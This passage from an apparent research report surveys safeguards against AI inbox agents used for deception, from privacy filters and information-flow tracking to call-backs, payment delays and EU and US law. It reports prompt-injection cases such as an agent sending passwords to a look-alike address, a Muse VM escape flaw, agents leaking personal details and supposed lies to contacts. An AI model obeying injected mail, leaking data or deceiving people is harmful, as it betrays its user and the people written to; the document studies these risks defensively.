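The agents were better at protecting obviously sensitive information. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Leak rates were highest for information from calendars. This pattern is bad for preventing deception that exploits relationships, because a travel date or a friend's favourite restaurant looks harmless but can make a pretext convincing.

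*CI-Work* (2026) tested workplace agents and found that models that conveyed more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Goel and Gurevych's instructions improved both results for the same models, which suggests that developers can avoid this trade-off.

A filter can also do better if it is given the message's purpose. Cai, Huang and Hou (2026) tested such a filter on 149 email tasks in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*. Before an email goes out, their software lists what the draft must keep, make vaguer or leave out. A small local model rewrites the draft to fit the list, and a larger one checks the result. If no version passes after a few attempts, the software doesn't send the email.

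Cai and colleagues compared this safeguard with an existing one, in which a checker returns bad drafts to the original agent. The number of leaking emails, calculated from their percentages, fell from 17 to 6, and the share of usable emails rose from 85.2% to 92.6%. But when requesters pressed for details such as exact figures or original records, leaking emails fell only from 42 to 28. The true numbers may be higher, because the checker and the model that counted leaks came from the same family and could have missed the same leaks.

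All these safeguards check for information that shouldn't be sent, so they are poorly suited to catching lies. If an agent falsely tells a hesitant dinner guest that an old friend has accepted, the message may contain no secret. The safeguards also do little to stop an intruder or a dishonest owner, who can read the agent's answers on the screen without sending anything.

### Tracking where information came from

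Some designs enforce their rules with ordinary code outside the model. The software attaches a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that lets an agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

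In the custody example, the list for the calendar entry might contain the user and the user's lawyer, while the list for the client's emails contains the user and the client. Only the user is on both. Once the agent has read the entry and the emails, this rule stops it from writing to the client without the user's approval, even to say that the user is busy, because the code tracks what the agent has read but not which parts influenced the message.

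One remedy is to label the parts of the calendar separately. If clients may know when the user is free, an agent that looks up only the free times can write to the client on its own. It could not do so if it also opened the hearing's title. Researchers call the spread of unnecessary restrictions "label creep". *Sightline* (2026) reports a method that removed more label creep than seven alternatives did, while keeping almost all the labels that help to catch attacks.

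These designs also mark data as trusted or untrusted to protect against prompt injection. Mail from outsiders counts as untrusted, and once the agent has read it, the software blocks important actions or asks the user first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a Microsoft system called FIDES, which can keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. A second model, which cannot send or change anything, reads the text and returns only a restricted kind of answer, such as a date. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark.

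Kolluri and colleagues report that designs of this kind can lower task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, because the code also blocks some harmless actions.

Their own design has a gap, too. It does more to stop an outsider from stealing information than to stop an agent from volunteering it. The design waives the rule about recipients if untrusted data played no part in the decision to send, so an agent that had read only the user's request and the user's own calendar entries could tell the client about the hearing.

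Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, is designed to stop outsiders who persuade an agent to disclose information without using hidden instructions. The user or the software first registers sensitive records and who may receive them. Code then tracks which records the agent reads and intercepts every attempt to send a message or share a file. If the recipient lacks permission, a separate model compares the draft with the protected records and either allows or blocks it. This model isn't given the outsider's conversation with the agent, so the outsider has less chance to influence its decision.

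FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items across eight kinds of attack. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the highest rate, 75.9%, among five safeguards that relied on models' judgement. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, its leakage rate was zero, compared with 34.7% for an existing checker.

FlowSeal did much worse when the agent should have shared information. In tests by Shim and colleagues where the person concerned would agree to the disclosure if the agent asked, FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the records, compared with 61% to 86% for four other safeguards, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. A user who wanted an agent to send tax records to an accountant might soon switch such a system off.

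It also protects only registered records and whatever the software recognizes as coming from them, so it suits a medical diagnosis better than much of what a mailbox shows about relationships. For example, a treasurer's habit of approving whatever the choir's chair requests may not appear in any single record, but an agent could infer it from two hundred ordinary, unregistered emails.

### Sending and approval

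An agent that can read mail but not send it can't write to the owner's contacts. *Agentic Email* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent also has no internet connection. It writes its proposed replies in a plain text file, where an attacker can't hide instructions from the person checking the replies. The essay acknowledges that this makes the agent far less capable. The arrangement also wouldn't stop an outsider's email from making the agent give its user a false summary.

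A less drastic option is to let the agent write only to people the user already knows. This could have stopped the agent in Varonis' test from sending passwords to an unfamiliar Gmail address that used the name of the team lead, Dan. It would still let an agent send a phishing link to the user's contacts. Nobody seems to have tested either restriction on an inbox agent.

Most products rely on asking the user for approval. This works best when a mistake is easy to see, such as a mention of a custody hearing in a draft to a client. A user may be less likely to notice that the recipient's address differs by one letter from the client's real one.

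There is little evidence on how carefully people check an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its requests, and that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Even a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were harmful, so the 93% doesn't prove carelessness. The share of harmful requests that users reject would be a more useful figure, but nobody seems to have measured it for email agents.

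Developers can try to make agents ask users for approval less often. In Muse, a separate program called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. Meta executives told Axios they knew constant requests could lead people to approve them by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and proceeds with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized.

Data-flow tracking can also reduce the number of approval requests, because the user needs to approve only actions that break a rule. Kolluri and colleagues found that basic tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many approvals as an agent that took the rules into account when planning.

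The method includes asking the user about the source of the instructions. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of approving each task. This saves time, but if the email comes from an imposter whom the user believes, the agent may carry out all ten tasks.

### What the provider can see

Muse already limits some kinds of access. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent can't see the user's real passwords or override Sentinel. Meta also shows users a record of what Muse has done and plans to do. If users found a search there that they hadn't made, perhaps for relatives who had lent them money, they would have reason to suspect an intruder.

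These measures restrict other people's access more than Meta's. Muse sends some data off the machine so that a model can process it and Meta can monitor the system. By default, Meta may also use what people ask its models, although users can opt out. The record of Muse's actions doesn't cover what Meta's staff or other systems do with the data.

The isolation between virtual machines can also fail. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta now pays outside researchers up to $300,000 to report security problems, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Sheasha acknowledges that Muse will still make mistakes.

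When Muse launched in September, Meta had promised but not yet delivered stronger protection against its own access to users' data. Meta said it would introduce a Confidential VM by the end of 2026, with the user's data and conversations encrypted by a key that only the user holds. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026), an All Systems Go! talk, explains that the company running the hardware can't read a confidential machine's memory. It proposes protecting stored data with a key that a separate service releases only after verifying the machine's identity.

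If Meta's version works as described, the company could not search a user's mail to identify the people they trust, even if its policies changed. That version would not protect against a malicious email, which the agent would decrypt and read like any other, or against an intruder logged in as the user, who would see whatever the user sees.

Encryption could also keep a provider from noticing that a user is planning to deceive a business partner's clients, because the provider can't see the user's conversations. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that providers can combine confidential computing with strong checks for misuse. It's unclear whether such checks would recognize a plausible lie about the partner's health.

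### Which safeguards cover which routes

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the safeguard's effect on at least part of that route. "Argued" means the safeguard could plausibly help but has not been tested this way, and "absent" means it does little or nothing on that route. The owner and the provider have separate columns because different safeguards apply to them.

None of the safeguards in the table restrains a dishonest owner, because they are mostly meant to protect the owner. The main obstacle is the model's willingness to refuse, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not refuse when a simulated user wanted leverage over a fellow board member.

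| Safeguard | Outsider | Intruder | Owner | Provider | Agent unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Argued | Argued | Absent | Argued | Argued |
| Memory limits and deletion | Argued | Argued | Absent | Argued | Argued |
| Privacy instructions and filters | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested for accidental leaks, not for lies |
| Data-flow tracking | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued for leaks, absent for lies |
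| Drafts only | Argued | Argued | Absent | Absent | Argued |
| Known recipients only | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued |
| User approval | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued |
| Record of the agent's actions | Argued | Argued | Absent | Absent | Argued |
| Confidential computing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent |
| Provider's limits on its own use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Argued | Absent |

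## Checks by recipients, payment firms and regulators

When a deceptive message comes from the real account of the person it names, recipients can't detect the deception by authenticating the sender or checking the address. If it continues an old conversation, the recipient can scroll up and see that the earlier emails are genuine.

The recipient can still contact the supposed sender another way, and a bank can hold or refund the payment. These checks don't depend on finding a flaw in the message, so they can work even if the deceiver learned everything from the target's inbox agent.

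### Calling back

The simplest check is to phone the supposed sender on a number that didn't come from the message. An intruder who controls a supplier's mailbox can reply to any email sent there, but usually can't answer the supplier's phone. The FTC similarly tells people who get texts demanding unpaid tolls to use a phone number or website they know is real.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US body for corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 professionals in January 2026. AFP (2026) quotes one whose company received an email with new bank details from someone posing as a client. The accounts staff called to confirm the details but used the number in the email. Luckily, the company's system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the real client, and the fraudster's account couldn't accept the wire transfer that followed.

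The table shows how many organizations use each safeguard against business email compromise, and how many of those users consider it very effective.

| Safeguard | Use it | Consider it very effective |
|---|---|---|
| Call a known contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Forbid staff to start payments on the basis of an email | 91% | 53% |
| Require a senior manager's approval above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
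| Use a passcode known only to the two parties | 42% | 52% |
| Train staff to recognize fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

These ratings are opinions, and the survey can't show what difference call-backs make because so few organizations do without them. No published trial seems to have measured how much fraud call-backs prevent. Google's records provide some indirect evidence that they help. The hijackers often claimed that the account owner's phone had been stolen, evidently because they expected a call to expose them.

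A text message is a weaker check than a call. In AFP's figures on mobile fraud, 36% of organizations reported fraudulent texts that came from a known number after the phone was compromised.

Asking a second person to approve a payment helps only if that person checks independently. Another AFP respondent described a scammer who took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every approval step. The approvers may all have relied on the same false invoice. In the simulated office described earlier, recipients missed more phishing when a second hijacked account vouched for the first by email.

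### Code words

Calling back to verify a request doesn't work if the real person can't answer, for example because they are on a plane. Families can prepare for this by agreeing on a code word. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study of blind and low-vision people, describes a participant whose neighbor lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency call that used an AI-generated voice. The participant's family then adopted code words.

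Recipients can no longer safely rely on recognizing a relative's voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook an AI-generated voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

*PITCH* (2024), a paper on detecting fake calls, suggests asking the caller personal questions as well as calling back. Personal questions are a weaker check against an agent with mailbox access, because old emails may contain the answers. A code word avoids this problem only if nobody in the family has ever emailed it or told it to an assistant. Starling Bank, which ran the British *Safe Phrases* campaign for code words, tells customers not to share theirs even with the bank.

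Nobody seems to have tested whether people remember to ask for a code word when a relative appears to be in trouble. According to ABC17 News, 8% of the more than 3,000 adults in Starling's 2024 survey said they would send whatever a friend or relative asked for, even if the call seemed strange. It is also unclear how common voice-cloning scams are. More than a quarter of those surveyed thought one had targeted them in the past year, but Starling says its own customers haven't reported the problem.

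### Are these checks too much trouble?

The main objection to call-backs and code words is that they burden honest people. Nearly all requests from colleagues and relatives are genuine, and each check takes time and may seem insulting. The checks also depend on the recipient remembering to use them while the deceiver is trying to rush them. Someone who believes their daughter is in a police station may not stop to ask for a code word.

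Defenders can argue that a single check through a separate channel, such as a phone call to the supplier, defeats even a perfect pretext, because an intruder can't answer the supplier's phone, however much they know about the business.

For businesses, the reply seems stronger than the objection, because they can limit the checks to risky requests. Suppose a company pays 500 invoices a month, ten of which have new bank details. At five minutes per call, checking every invoice would take about 42 hours, while checking those ten would take 50 minutes. The company can also set its payment software to hold payments to a new account until someone logs the verification call, so that a rushed employee can't skip it. The objection is more serious for families, who have no such software.

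Calling the sender also fails when the sender is the one deceiving the recipient. In the earlier example of a consultant who lies about a business partner's health, clients would need to call the partner.

### What training achieves

Employers often train staff to recognize phishing, but large controlled studies have found little benefit. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of a California healthcare organization through eight months of test emails in 2023. They randomly assigned each employee to no training or to one of four kinds of training, which appeared after the employee clicked a test link.

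On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Failure rates varied far more by email, from 1.8% for a fake Outlook password notice to 30.8% for a fake change to vacation policy. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. How recently someone had taken the annual security course made no significant difference.

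In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit among people who had already made a mistake. They sent three test emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company in 2021. The table covers employees who fell for at least one email and had yet to receive another.

| What happened after a mistake | People | Fell for all three emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 7.9% |
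| Training page | 151 | 0.7% |
| Warning email, but no training page | 136 | 1.5% |

The warning said that another mistake would lead to compulsory training. The warning worked about as well as the training page, so Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson. The percentages represent only ten, one and two people, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

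*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company and found no significant effect of training on clicks or reports. The untrained group had just 462 people, too few to reliably detect a difference as small as the one in California. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones, which had few visible errors and fitted the company's normal business. An accurate message from a colleague's real account would probably be even harder to recognize as phishing.

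Training might even do harm. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on a test email and seeing the training page raised a person's chance of clicking on the next test by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, possibly because a mistake without consequences makes people bolder. Pages that urged people to report phishing or appealed to emotion largely eliminated the increase. The study analyzed a university's records from 2016 to 2020 and was not a randomized trial, so it is weaker evidence than the other three studies.

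None of the three trials used messages personalized for each recipient. Lain and colleagues say their emails contained no data about the recipient and didn't impersonate any real employee. The results therefore can't show whether training protects people against deception that exploits their relationships, though training is probably no more effective against more convincing messages.

*Engineered Persuasion* recommends teaching people that personal details don't prove a message is genuine, and that they should verify and report it. This seems more useful than teaching them to look for spelling mistakes, but the study didn't test any training. A trial could test it by measuring how many people call back to verify a message, which click rates don't show.

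Reporting an email can protect colleagues even if training doesn't. In 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group that Rozema and Davis examined, someone reported the email before anyone clicked. Reporting offers less protection against a message written for one person, because nobody else receives it.

### Warnings and filters

A mail program could warn users about what a message asks for, whoever sent it. For example, it might flag the first time a supplier changes its bank details. This could work even when the message comes from a hijacked account, but the available tests provide little evidence on this. The lateral phishing detector described earlier relied heavily on links and the number of recipients, and in Heiding's test Claude often pointed to the sender's address. Neither test shows how well software would catch an accurate, link-free message from a familiar account.

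Too many warnings would train users to ignore them. Only 17% of the organizations in AFP's survey use AI against payment fraud.

### Checking, delaying and refunding payments

Even if a message fools the victim, the scammer gets no money until the payment goes through. Britain has the best evidence on stopping scams at the payment stage, because its Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess its rules. An authorised push payment (APP) is a transfer that the victim makes personally.

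British banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. If a fake invoice gives a real supplier's name with a scammer's account number, the customer should see a warning. A scammer can try to explain the mismatch in advance, perhaps by saying the supplier has a new parent company. The largest banking groups introduced the check from 2020, before the period Frontier Economics studied, so its evaluation doesn't measure the check's effect. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025.

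Since October 30, 2024, British payment firms have also been able to delay some suspicious payments by up to a further 72 hours, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes this as a chance to "break the spell" of a fraud. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a firm needs an objective, factual reason for its suspicion and should use the time to contact the payer or others, such as the police.

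The delay could be especially useful against a message timed to arrive while a manager is on a flight, because the manager would probably land before the money left. Catching fraud before the money leaves matters because sending firms have recovered only 16% of the money in qualifying claims under the current refund rules. No study seems to have measured how much fraud the delays prevent.

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most consumers whom a scammer tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. This gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that scammers use, which it can do without seeing the deceptive message.

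In the first year, the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million a year. The PSR attributes the whole fall to the policy, while Frontier Economics more cautiously considers the policy a key driver, partly because fraud fell most at the firms that had previously had the most. But the rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The estimate also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report, and some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rules, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

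Refunds to victims rose from 54% to 65% of all losses to these scams, including losses that the rules don't cover. For qualifying claims, firms refunded 88% of the money in the first 18 months, according to PSR (2026) data. The PSR has found no sign that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless, as some people had worried they would. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care.

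The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities. A choir that is a small charity might get its money back if its treasurer pays a fake invoice. A company with a large finance department would not, even though knowledge of relationships seems most valuable to scammers who target businesses.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

In the United States, the FTC's Impersonation Rule lets the agency sue people who pose as a business or government body, recover money for victims and seek civil penalties. Quartz reports that the rule took effect in April 2024. By mid-2026, the FTC had brought a dozen actions under it and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025.

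The cases the FTC names under the rule include American Tax Service, which it accused of posing as the tax authority, and Accelerated Debt Settlement, which it accused of posing as government bodies and businesses to sell debt relief to older adults. In April 2026, the FTC filed a complaint against Innovative Partners over health insurance sales. These cases show that the rule reaches defendants with business names and customers, who are easier to find than an anonymous scammer abroad.

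A scammer who pretends to be someone's sister isn't posing as a business or government body, so the rule doesn't apply, though ordinary fraud laws still do. The FTC's public education has a similar limit. Its Never Ever campaign, run with other agencies and companies in June 2026, taught people what real officials and businesses never do. For example, the FTC says it will never tell anyone to transfer money. There is no equivalent list for a sister, because a real sister might need a loan.

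### Contacts who never consented

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people who appear in someone else's mailbox. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including an agent's conclusion that a contact named Priya is the user's sister and owes the user money. But a company doesn't always need Priya's consent to use that information. It may be able to rely on its "legitimate interests" if Priya's own interests and rights don't outweigh them.

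The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some officials to disclose their partners' names online. It ruled that a partner's name can count as sensitive data because it can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an agent's note that two people are a couple could be sensitive data about both of them. A company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process such data. It needs explicit consent or another specific exception, and a contact who has never heard of the agent hasn't given consent.

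The GDPR also has gaps. It exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so a user who asks an agent about their own family is normally exempt. The company that supplies the agent is not exempt, but its duties depend on whether it decides how to use the data or only follows the user's instructions. If it decides, it must normally tell people when it gets their data from someone else, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort. The company might argue that writing to every user's contacts would take that much effort.

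Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative in a scam. The ban would probably also cover a criminal service that reads stolen mail and writes to victims in their boss's name, but it may not deter people who already break fraud laws.

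The ban fits ordinary inbox agents less well. If an outsider's email tricks an agent into sending phishing emails, the company that built the agent didn't design it to deceive anyone. If an agent falsely tells a dinner guest that an old friend is coming, the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply. It isn't obvious whether an agent counts as "purposefully" deceptive if it learned in training to tell damaging lies whenever they helped it complete a task. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, so some details may have changed.
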